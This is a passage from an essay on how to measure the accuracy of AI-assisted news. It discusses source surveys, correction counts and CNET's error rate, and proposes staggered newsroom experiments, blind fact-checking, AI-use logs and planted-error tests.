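Maier conducted the last survey with Philip Meyer. Its total includes subjective errors, such as a story that the source considered sensational. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) put the figure for factual errors alone at 48 per cent. They repeated the survey at five Swiss newspapers, where sources found factual errors in 60 per cent of stories.

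A source can find errors that an outsider cannot. This explains the tenfold difference between the 2005 and 2025 results better than a change in accuracy does, since newspapers almost certainly did not become ten times more accurate in that time. The most common factual complaint in the American survey was misquotation, which sources reported in 21 per cent of stories. Someone checking an article years later, without a recording of the interview, cannot tell whether the quotations are correct.

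That may not explain the whole gap. Porlezza and colleagues describe an Irish study in which researchers themselves fact-checked 54 newspaper items and found errors in 29. Russell and colleagues may have checked less thoroughly or ignored trivial mistakes. Either way, their 5 per cent is probably well below the real error rate of human-written news. The 41 per cent for AI-generated articles may also be too low, so the true ratio could be quite different from 8.2.

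Sources can also be wrong when they allege errors. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, took sources' complaints about 270 stories in two newspapers in San Jose, California, to the stories' reporters. The reporters disputed 78 per cent of the alleged errors. They accepted 46 per cent of the objective ones, such as misspellings and wrong numbers, but only 5 per cent of those involving judgement. Reporters have an interest in denying mistakes, and the older and more experienced ones admitted more. Still, Tillinghast concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion.

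Surveys of sources have a further weakness when used to check AI text, because an expert the software invented cannot answer a questionnaire.

### Corrections as a measure

Corrections are a poor measure of whether a rule reduces errors, though they are much easier to count than the errors themselves. According to Slate, none of the ten newspapers in Maier's study had corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its flawed stories. At such low rates, a small change in how an outlet handles complaints can affect the number of corrections more than a large change in its accuracy.

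Suppose an outlet publishes 500 flawed articles a year and corrects 2 per cent of them, or 10. It then adopts an AI rule and, as part of the same effort, appoints someone to answer complaints. Flawed articles fall to 400 a year, but the outlet now corrects 5 per cent of them, or 20. Its corrections have doubled even though it publishes a fifth fewer flawed articles.

*The New York Times* had a similar experience without AI, publishing about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. Slate's Jack Shafer thought the increase reflected the paper's efforts to solicit corrections through email and a toll-free number, not a decline in its reporting.

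Corrections can also appear long after the errors. In 2009 the ombudsman of *The Washington Post* found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004, and the paper called in 30 editors and other staff for training. The number of corrections it published that year would have depended partly on how quickly staff worked through the backlog.

Small numbers of corrections also make patterns hard to establish. Maier's data suggested that newspapers were more likely to correct front-page stories and those with many errors, but he could not establish this with only 23 corrections to analyse, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). A newsroom judging its AI rule by a year of corrections would probably have even fewer.

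### CNET's 53 per cent

The best-known error figure for AI journalism is CNET's correction of 41 of 77 articles, or 53 per cent. In Maier's study, newspapers corrected 23 of the roughly 2,480 stories that sources replied about, or about 1 per cent. Comparing the two rates misleadingly makes CNET's AI tool look more than fifty times worse than newspaper reporters.

But CNET checked all 77 articles for problems, whereas the newspapers mostly corrected errors that someone had complained about. Sources said that 48 per cent of American newspaper stories contained a factual error. At that rate, 37 of the 77 articles would have contained one, not far below the 41 that CNET corrected.

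That does not mean the tool was about as accurate as a reporter, because the two counts covered different kinds of problems. Many of the sources' complaints were about misquotation, but an explainer on compound interest contains no quotations. CNET's corrections included vague wording and unoriginal phrases, which sources would not have counted as factual errors.

CNET does not seem to have published a second audit of its AI-assisted articles. An audit of those published under its June 2023 policy could have shown whether errors became less common. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, records what CNET did about the errors but does not measure its later accuracy.

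### An experiment with newsroom rules

A newspaper chain could test a rule by introducing it in some newsrooms before others. McClatchy, with 29 daily newspapers, would be large enough. Suppose 24 newsrooms that already used AI took part. After three months, six of them, picked at random, would adopt the rule, and six more would follow every three months until all had it. Until the last group adopted the rule, researchers could compare newsrooms that had it with those that didn't.

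A staggered experiment needs newsrooms still waiting to adopt the rule as a comparison, because the software keeps changing. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles and found them more accurate than earlier audits had suggested. If a newsroom adopted a rule in 2025 and switched to a better model in 2026, its errors might fall even if everyone ignored the rule. In the experiment, all the newsrooms would get the better model at the same time, so it could not explain a difference between them. Neither could an election or a busy storm season, if it affected all the newsrooms alike.

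Random selection matters too, because if editors could volunteer to go first, the most careful newsrooms might do so, and their articles might have had fewer errors even without the rules.

The chain would also have to choose which rule to test. It could require half the newsrooms to have an editor read and approve AI text, and the other half to have someone trace every claim to its source. Tracing claims takes far longer, so a publisher would want to know how many more errors it prevents.

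### Random samples and blind checking

Researchers would draw articles at random from everything the newsrooms had published and remove bylines, dates and AI labels, so that checkers could not tell whether the rule applied or whether AI had helped. Two checkers would independently check each article against documents and recordings. They would also question the people quoted in it, as Maier did, because those people can spot errors that don't appear in any public record.

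Maier's team collected all the stories it needed from each newspaper before sending out any questionnaires for that paper, so that reporters would not find out that anyone was measuring their accuracy. An AI study should do the same, because journalists who know about it may take unusual care while it lasts.

The checkers would need a written definition of an error before they began, since even the fact-checking specialists in the NewsBench test often disagreed about which claims were false. They should count omissions separately, because a rule that reduced false claims might not reduce omissions. Missing essential information was the most common complaint in the American survey of sources, who reported it in 28 per cent of stories, and AI summaries are prone to the same fault.

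### Logs of AI use

The newsrooms would also have to log when journalists used AI and what they used it for, starting before any of them adopted the rule. A log could record the use of AI for research and proofreading, which a detector would miss, and who reviewed the result.

It would also greatly reduce the number of articles researchers have to check. Suppose the error rates from Russell and colleagues' audit applied everywhere, and mixed articles had errors as rarely as human-written ones. Of every 1,000 articles, about 69 would contain an error, and AI would have written 21 of those. A rule that halved the error rate of AI-generated articles would reduce the total only to about 58. The table shows how many articles researchers would have to check to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, by the usual statistical standard.

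| Articles in the sample | With an error, no rule | With an error, under the rule | Articles to check in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 6.9% | 5.8% | About 8,000 |
| AI-generated articles only | 41% | 20.5% | About 80 |

Both numbers would have to be higher in practice, because articles from the same newsroom tend to have similar faults. But the contrast explains why a rule could easily work well without noticeably changing overall error rates or correction counts.

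Checking only the logged articles can mislead, because a rule may change what journalists log. After a ban, some might keep using AI but stop recording it. The remaining entries would come from the most conscientious people, and the rule would appear to have improved accuracy. Medical journals have also had trouble with self-reporting. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2 per cent of publications by March 2025, but that few authors in *JAMA Network Open* disclosed using AI, despite the journal's disclosure policy.

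Researchers could run a detector over a sample of unlogged articles to look for hidden use. It would miss some, since the detector in the medical study flagged only 40 per cent of the papers whose authors had acknowledged using a language model. Researchers would therefore still need a random sample of all articles, so that the comparison between newsrooms does not depend on journalists keeping honest logs.

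### Planted errors

A rule can reduce published errors if reporters make fewer mistakes in their drafts, perhaps because they use AI for fewer stories, or if editors catch more of the mistakes. Published articles alone do not show which of these happened, because they do not contain the errors that editors removed.

To measure how well editors catch errors with and without the rule, researchers could insert known errors into some drafts before editing. If editors caught 30 of 50 planted errors without the rule and 40 of 50 with it, their catch rate would have risen from 60 to 80 per cent. Editors would have to agree to the test in advance, without knowing which drafts were affected. Someone outside the editing process would keep a list of the planted errors and, before publication, remove any that the editors missed.

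The planted errors would have to be rare, because an editor who expects one in every third draft will read more suspiciously than usual, and the test will overstate the normal catch rate. They should also resemble the mistakes that AI makes. Most editors would notice a councillor elected in 2051, but they might miss an accusation attributed to the wrong witness.
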